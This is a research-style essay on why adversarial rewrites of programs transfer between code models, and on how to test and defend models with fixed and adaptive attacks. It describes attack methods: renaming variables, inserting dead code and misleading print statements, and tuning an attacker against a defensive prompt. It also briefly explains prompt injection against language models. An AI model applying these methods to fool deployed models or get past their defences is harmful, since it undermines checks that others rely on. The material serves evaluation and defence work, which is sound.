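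Label noise can make a model fragile even if the data contain no obvious non-robust cue. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a network to distinguish all-black images (pixel value −1) from all-white ones (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, and adversarial changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. It had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile while learning to fit the wrong labels.

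Two code models fine-tuned on the same mislabelled functions might become vulnerable to small changes in the same programs. To check whether this explains transfer, an experimenter could fine-tune the target on different functions from the same source. The target should still learn any cue that holds across the source, but it would memorise different errors.

Shared useful features are a poor explanation for errors by weak classifiers, which have learned little that is useful. A classifier's output can itself serve as a feature, and if it is right on a share a of programs, its usefulness is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. For Li and Tang's defect classifiers, this is about 0.15 for CodeBERT, 0.18 for CodeT5 and −0.12 for UniXcoder. The explanation is more plausible for the authorship classifiers, which were much more accurate.

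The cue may also not be a flaw. Ilyas and colleagues were interested in patterns that people can't see, but variable names are written for people. In the code-search ablation, words from the query carried much of the transfer, and they might also mislead a programmer skimming the results. Such names still meet the formal definition of a non-robust feature, since renaming can reverse them. But two models that treat `load` as evidence of loading needn't share any hidden weakness.

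The code2vec results suggest that the plain meaning of names only partly explains the attack's success. Copying the wanted method name into the code worked 10.6% of the time on average, compared with 28.2% for names chosen by their frequency in the training data. Some of those statistical associations may also be obvious to a Java programmer, and finding out would require asking programmers to do the task on the renamed methods. Even for images, the distinction between non-robust features and those people can interpret may not be sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that non-robust features typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger, interpretable ones.

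Finally, code models often share starting weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and don't directly use features of the data. Such bugs should rarely transfer between independently trained networks. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT weren't trained independently, so transfer between them would be weak evidence for shared features. CodeBERT and CodeT5 are a better pair to test.

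### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment to show that adversarial changes to images contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training image, and change the image slightly until the classifier gives that label.
3. Store the changed image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

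Every changed dog still looks like a dog to a person but has the label "cat", so the features a person can see would not help the new network classify ordinary images. If it does well on them, the small changes must have contained something that also predicts "cat" in real photographs.

There were two versions, one with wrong labels chosen at random and one with a fixed rule, such as always labelling dogs as cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* reports these accuracies on unmodified test images:

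| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-label version has lower accuracy but provides better evidence, because the visible features all point to the wrong answer. A network that learned "things shaped like dogs are cats" would score below the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10.

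When the target labels are random, robust features can leak into the adversarial perturbations. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a linear classifier that used only provably robust features. It scored 23.5% when trained on the random-label dataset and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-label one. Robust features therefore explain some of the random-label result but apparently none of the fixed-label result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share of the result than Goh's comparison suggests.

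To connect the experiment to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-label images made with a single ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This would be expected if shared features caused the transfer, although a trend across five architectures could have other causes.

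*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without adversarial changes. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. A new network trained on only the 18,768 wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace interprets the relabelling experiment as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

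In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this kind of distillation supports their view. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A new network trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. The new network therefore learns a useful feature from the first, and the result holds even when their architectures differ.

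*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard for the usefulness of non-robust features. If they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. A feature could fail this standard and still explain transfer between classifiers trained for the same task, since the classifiers only need to share features that help with that task.

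### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

Nakkiran's main reply was to construct adversarial images that work on one network and almost no others. The method changes an image x′ to minimise

L(f, x′, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, right label)

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other networks with the same architecture. Minimising this sum pushes f towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten at the right one. Nakkiran tested the results on newly trained networks that had played no part in the search, then repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. In the last column, a dog counts as correct if the network gives the shifted label, such as "cat".

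| Attack and limit on changes | Fools f | Fools a new network | Relabelling: accuracy on true labels | Relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, whole image | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, whole image | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images rarely transferred, and networks trained on them associated the visible features with the wrong labels, as a person would expect. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and the search method affects which kind an attacker finds.

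Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's result. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a model's bugs wouldn't remove the problem. They also see the result as further support for the link with transfer, because a new network trained on the images that didn't transfer learned nothing useful. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of architectures, it fell close to the trend.

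This reply is persuasive about the link but doesn't establish how strong it is. Nakkiran's method avoids anything the other ten networks respond to, including fragility unrelated to useful features, so the experiment can't show how much of the standard attack's 52.1% transfer comes from those features. Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks trained on their fixed-label data learned the non-robust associations better than the robust ones. Nakkiran's standard attack gave the same pattern with the whole-image limit but the opposite pattern with the per-pixel limit.

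In the same exchange, Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. In the invented dataset, for example, one can define a new feature that equals the `for`-loop cue, except that its sign flips if the program has a variable called `zzqx`. No program in the dataset does, so the new feature has the same usefulness as the cue, 0.3. But renaming a variable to `zzqx` always flips the new feature's sign, so it is non-robust.

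Finding a feature that meets the definition therefore proves little. An experiment has to show that models learn real cues that an attack can reverse, and relabelling can do this. If the search had only added `zzqx` to each function, the loops would remain but with the wrong labels, so a new model would learn the loop cue backwards and do badly on ordinary programs. Engstrom and colleagues make the same point in reply to a similar construction by Goh.

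### Running the experiment on programs

Suppose the surrogate uses the naming cue in the invented dataset, and the experimenter reverses every label and renames variables until the surrogate gives the new answer. The naming cue now agrees with the new label in every program, while the loop cue agrees in only 35% of them. A new model trained on these programs will learn the naming cue and be right on 70% of the original programs.

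Now suppose the search fools the surrogate by adding meaningless unused variables, such as `qx7` for one label and `vz2` for the other. The new model can learn these perfectly, but they never appear in ordinary programs, so if it learned nothing else, it would be right about half the time on those programs. If it also learned the original naming cue backwards, its accuracy could fall to 30%.

For a real test, a task with many labels would be better:

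1. Fine-tune a surrogate to identify the authors of programs.
2. Assign each training program to the next author in a fixed order, and search for a small rewrite that makes the surrogate name that author.
3. Keep the programs for which the search succeeds, with the wrong author as the label.
4. Train a new model on them, with starting weights unrelated to the surrogate's.
5. Measure its accuracy on unmodified programs with their true authors.
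6. Repeat with random rewrites and the same wrong labels, and with unmodified programs that the surrogate misclassified.

The random rewrites show how well a new model performs when the edits contain no chosen cue. Using the unmodified programs reproduces Wallace's experiment and shows how much a new model can learn from the surrogate's mistakes alone.

Programs raise some problems that images don't. Dead code can be long enough to contain a typical piece of another author's work, which would add visible, meaningful features to the rewritten program. Limiting the attack to renaming one or two variables would avoid this. Targeted searches also often fail on code. DAMP reached the target label in an average of 38.5% of cases across the ten method names, so the relabelled set might consist mainly of programs whose labels are easy to change. The controls should use the same programs where possible.

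No one appears to have published the relabelling experiment with programs. It requires training on incorrect labels, but *Adversarial Robustness for Code* and *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* both use adversarial training, which keeps the correct ones.

### Results that would help to decide

| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open | Available for code? |
|---|---|---|---|
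| Surrogate and target give the same wrong label more often than by chance | The rewrite pushes both models towards a particular answer | Whether the cue comes from the data, shared weights or ordinary word meaning | Apparently not |
| Adversarial rewrites fool the target more often than matched random ones | The search found something that also affects the target | Whether it is a useful cue or a more disruptive edit | Only roughly, for models that write comments |
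| Transfer falls after removing a cue from the target's training data | That cue causes part of the transfer | What causes the rest | Apparently not |
| A model trained on relabelled adversarial programs does well on ordinary ones | The rewrites contain useful cues | How much a given target relies on them | Apparently not |

Agreement on a wrong label would be strong evidence in code2vec's task, which has about 200,000 possible method names, but much weaker evidence in the variable-misuse task, where a model chooses from at most about five variables.

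Removing a cue is the most direct test of cause and effect. To test the name `buf`, for example, an experimenter could fine-tune three copies of the target. The first is trained on the original data. The second is trained on data in which `buf` has been moved at random between functions, so that it appears equally often but no longer predicts a defect. The third is a control, trained on data in which an equally common name that the attack doesn't use has been moved in the same way. The experimenter then tests all three on the same adversarial programs, found on a surrogate trained on the original data.

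Suppose the conditional transfer rates are 40% for the original, 18% without the `buf` cue and 38% for the control. Scrambling a name has little effect in itself, so about 20 of the 40 points depend on the target having learned that `buf` predicts a defect. The experimenter should also run the random control on each copy, because changing the training data could make the target more or less vulnerable to any renaming. If transfer stayed at 40% without the cue, the model might have learned the same association in pretraining, and the experimenter would need to repeat the test with models trained from scratch.

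In the nearest published experiment, Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec without any variable names, so renaming variables could not affect it. It still had an F1 score of 90.4 on methods that the original model had named correctly, so most of those methods evidently contain enough other evidence to identify their names. But removing every variable name goes too far, because the resulting model can't be used to find which names caused an attack to transfer.

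## Using transferred programs to test or train a model

An evaluator can test models with transferred adversarial programs without knowing why they transfer. Searching on a surrogate and checking that each rewrite preserves behaviour take the most work, but the evaluator does them only once. Testing each new model then takes only three queries per program.

Attacking every model directly takes far more queries than transferring programs from a surrogate. Duan and colleagues needed an average of about 1,500 queries to attack CodeBERT's vulnerability detector. In code search, *Vulnerable Code Search* used 1,000 calls to Voyage-code-3 to score 1,000 rewrites found on CodeT5+. Running CodeAttack directly on Voyage-code-3 took about 10.8 million calls. The transferred rewrites also raised similarity about five times as much as CodeAttack's.

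Building the set once also makes it practical to check the programs' behaviour carefully. Duan and colleagues put rewritten functions back into the source files of Juliet, a collection of test programs with known flaws. They could build and run about 88% of the cases with stable results, and over 98% of the rewrites in those cases behaved as before. An evaluator could discard the rest and reuse the verified programs on every later model.

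### What a fixed set can show

A target model's failure on a transferred program is a real failure if the model answered the original program correctly and the rewrite leaves the right answer unchanged, regardless of which model the search used. A control with random edits shows whether the search was necessary, but failing on random edits too does not make the model more robust.

The failure rate is a lower bound. Call a program vulnerable if the target fails on at least one of its allowed rewrites. A fixed set usually tries only one rewrite per program, so:

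share of programs with an observed failure ≤ share of programs that are vulnerable

If the target fails on 60 of 500 programs, at least 12% of them are vulnerable, and the true share could be as high as 100%. Testing more programs would make the 12% figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true share, because each program would still get only one rewrite.

An adaptive attack, which runs a new search against the model or defence under test, can raise the bound. Suppose it fools the same target on 210 of the 500 programs, including 45 of the 60 failures from the fixed set. It missed the other 15, so the evaluator now knows of 225 vulnerable programs, or 45%. If a fixed set finds more failures than an adaptive attack, the adaptive search is probably too weak. Results from code search suggest this can happen, since names found on CodeT5+ raised OASIS's scores more than names found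 on OASIS itself.

A low failure rate on the fixed set alone may mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. The target's developers may also have trained it on the same programs or adjusted a defence until it handled them.

Ranking models on a fixed set of programs can also be unfair. A set made by attacking CodeBERT will probably make its close relative GraphCodeBERT look less robust than CodeT5. CodeBERT would fail on every program if the set contained only successful attacks. A fairer ranking would use sets from several unrelated surrogates and leave each surrogate out of the results for its own set.

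*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example from outside code. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page. Attacks in a fixed benchmark rarely succeeded against some defences, but adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the fixed test covered 420 cases, while the adaptive test covered only 40 from a subset described as vulnerable.

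### Fine-tuning CodeT5+ to resist the attack

*Vulnerable Code Search* provides the clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive tests for a code model. It fine-tuned two versions of CodeT5+ to score the right function for a query above a function that the attack had rewritten to match the same query. The robust-only version trained only on these pairs, while the mixed version also trained on ordinary examples from CosQA.

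The group then tested both versions on rewrites found earlier on the original CodeT5+ and on OASIS, and ran a new attack on each version using its own weights. The last three columns give the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Version of CodeT5+ | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 5 | Old attack from CodeT5+ | Old attack from OASIS | New attack on this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
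| Original | 72.4 | 88.0 | 39.90 | 22.25 | same as old attack |
| Robust-only | 34.1 | 42.6 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed | 72.3 | 89.4 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

(Recall at 5 is the percentage of queries for which the right function is among the top five results.)

Results on the fixed set alone overstate how well mixed fine-tuning worked. On that set, it cut the old attack's gain by 90% and kept search quality about the same. But the new attack gained 34.70 points, or 87% of the attack's original gain. The model had mostly learned to resist the old rewrites, and other names worked nearly as well.

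The new names found on the mixed version also transferred, raising similarity by 15.54 points on OASIS, 29.93 on Nomic and 22.61 on Voyage. These gains are 76% to 86% of those from the original CodeT5+ in the main experiment, although the two experiments may have used different pairs. An attacker could therefore still use the fine-tuned model as a surrogate.

Robust-only fine-tuning made the model much more resistant to the new attack, but recall at 5 fell by more than half. The negative numbers mean that rewriting a function to match a query now lowered its score. The model may have learned to penalize names that match the query, which would hurt recall because the right function often has matching names too.

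Even the 7.14 figure needs some caution. It is about a fifth of the original model's normal gap between right answers and irrelevant functions, but fine-tuning may have narrowed that gap, and *Vulnerable Code Search* doesn't report the new one. The search may also have worked badly on the robust-only version, since the rewrites it found there raised similarity by only 3.87 to 6.57 points on the other three models, whose scales hadn't changed. Testing the robust-only version on rewrites found on the mixed version would help show whether it is robust or just hard to search.

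### Training on one attack and testing on another

Results on a fixed set can also fail to predict how a model handles a different attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on programs from ALERT, CARROT and their own GraphCodeAttack. ALERT and the version of CARROT they used both rename variables, but only ALERT is designed to choose natural names. GraphCodeAttack finds code patterns associated with particular predictions and inserts them as dead code.

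They tested the retrained models on programs that each attack had found against the same model before retraining. In effect, the old version is the surrogate and the retrained version is the target. The table shows how often the retrained models identified the right author.

| Model | Trained on programs from | CARROT's set | ALERT's set | GraphCodeAttack's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | CARROT | 25.3% | 81.0% | 29.2% |
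| CodeBERT | ALERT | 67.8% | 87.4% | 60.7% |
| CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 37.9% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | CARROT | 0.0% | 51.4% | 1.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 2.5% | 96.2% | 2.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack | 2.5% | 91.4% | 41.4% |

GraphCodeBERT trained on ALERT's programs got 96.2% of ALERT's set right but only 2.5% of CARROT's, even though both attacks rename variables. An evaluator with only ALERT's set would have thought the problem nearly solved. Something may be wrong with the CARROT results, because GraphCodeBERT got none of CARROT's set right even after training on CARROT's own programs. But the ALERT-trained model also got only 2.7% of GraphCodeAttack's set right, so testing on ALERT's set alone would be misleading even if the CARROT results were discarded.

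High scores on these sets can also exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. Each set contains only programs that the old model got wrong, so any retraining that changes its errors will improve the score. For clone detection, the retrained models got between 90% and 97% right, regardless of which attacks supplied the training and test programs. Retraining of any kind might have produced most of this improvement, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't include a model retrained on ordinary programs for comparison.

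Duan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. They attacked half of the test data to make training programs and the other half to make fixed test sets. On the test set made with their own attack, Strike, vulnerability detectors trained on Strike's programs averaged 68.6% accuracy. Detectors trained on programs from two other attacks, CODA and ALERT, averaged 55.4% and 50.8%. The ALERT-trained detectors did little better than random guessing, which would score 50% on this two-label task.

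For code summarization, the choice of attack made little difference. Models trained on programs from Strike, BeamAttack and ALERT had average BLEU scores of 13.6, 13.6 and 12.9 on ALERT's set, so training on ALERT's own programs gave the lowest score. Duan and colleagues state that their test measures performance on these fixed subsets, not robustness on the full test data, and they do not report attacking the retrained models again.

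### Training one model on another's programs

These experiments change the attack between training and testing. No published experiment on code appears to have tested whether training on adversarial programs found on one model, such as CodeBERT, can protect another, such as CodeT5.

The closest result is for the mixed version of CodeT5+, on which the gain from OASIS's rewrites fell from 22.25 to 4.42. *Vulnerable Code Search* doesn't name the model used to find the training rewrites, but it was most likely the original CodeT5+. If so, training on rewrites found with one surrogate helped protect CodeT5+ against those found with another. But the training rewrites would then have come from CodeT5+ itself, not from a different model, and the adaptive attack still succeeded.

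In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues trained image models on adversarial examples generated against other networks. This training made the models more resistant to transferred attacks, but later attacks that transferred better reduced their accuracy again.

Cross-model training could help less with code if few programs transfer. At a conditional transfer rate of 20%, the model being trained would already answer four in five adversarial programs correctly. Those programs might still add useful variety to the training data. To train with GraphCodeAttack, Nguyen and colleagues inserted its patterns at random, without running a search on the model for each program. They found no significant difference in authorship attribution between this and training on ALERT's programs. Programs may therefore not need to fool a model to be useful for training it.

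A direct test could work as follows:

1. Find adversarial programs on CodeBERT, and keep all versions of the same function together when splitting them into training and test sets.
2. Fine-tune four copies of CodeT5 for the same number of steps. One uses ordinary data only, and the others add CodeBERT's adversarial programs, programs found on CodeT5 itself, or matched random rewrites.
3. Test every copy on held-out programs found on CodeBERT and on a third model, such as UniXcoder.
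4. Run an adaptive attack on every copy.

If the copy trained on CodeBERT's programs beats the random-rewrite copy only on CodeBERT's held-out set, it has learned to handle only that surrogate's programs. If it also does better on UniXcoder's set, that would show broader protection against transfer. If it does better under the adaptive attack, that would be evidence of real robustness.

### Prompts that undo known rewrites

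Users of a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried this as a defence in 2023 on the programs from their seq2seq experiment. They assumed that the defender knows which kinds of rewrite the attacker can use and has some examples. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-Instant-1 | Claude-2 |
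|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.49% | 21.04% | 25.11% | 22.99% |
| Attacked programs with their correct names | 30.15% | 14.63% | 9.70% | 10.91% |
| Instruction to remove `if false` and print statements | 24.71% | 16.57% | 19.20% | 20.97% |
| Instruction GPT-4 wrote from examples | 10.48% | 4.30% | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction GPT-4 wrote knowing the kinds of rewrite | 6.07% | 3.86% | not tested | not tested |

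The best prompt contained instructions to remove added print statements and dead code, correct replaced literals and restore the original names. With this prompt, GPT-4 misnamed about 4% of the attacked functions and about 5% of the originals, so the attack no longer caused extra errors. The result is strong, but only for this set. The prompt lists the attack's edits, and a model can only guess at names the attack has removed.

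The 2024 version of the paper also tests the defences against the attack that inserts misleading print statements. With five inserted statements, the attack success rate against GPT-4 was 21.94% without a defence. It was 22.24% with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4 on the seq2seq programs, even though that prompt mentions print statements. The shorter handwritten instruction reduced the rate to 12.69%, and the examples of attacked programs reduced it to 8.81%.

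Zhang and colleagues didn't design either attack to get past the defences. An adaptive attacker would run the search with the defensive prompt in place to find edits that still work. For example, the attacker could replace `if false` with an always-false condition that is harder to recognise, or make the print statements look like ordinary logging.

### How to report the results

A report should name the surrogate and the attack, and say whether the target's developers had access to the adversarial programs or to others generated by the same attack.

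Evaluators should report the results of transferred and adaptive attacks side by side for the same original programs. In this invented example, an evaluator tests CodeT5 before and after adversarial fine-tuning. The last four columns give failure rates on 400 programs that both versions answered correctly before any attack.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Random rewrite | Transferred from CodeBERT | Adaptive attack | Either attack |
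|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78% | 8% | 30% | 62% | 66% |
| After fine-tuning | 77% | 7% | 9% | 55% | 56% |

The transferred failures fell by 21 percentage points, but the share of programs with a known failure fell by only 10. Reporting only the results on the fixed set would make the defence look much better than it is. The adaptive attack should use the same kinds of edit as the transferred one and have full knowledge of the defence, including any added prompt. If its budget is too small for all 400 programs, the evaluator should choose a random sample and report the results of both attacks on it.

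When the tested models change, the evaluator should rebuild the set using surrogates more similar to the new models, and keep some of the new programs private so that developers can't train on them. The evaluator can still use the old set to check whether a new version repeats known mistakes.
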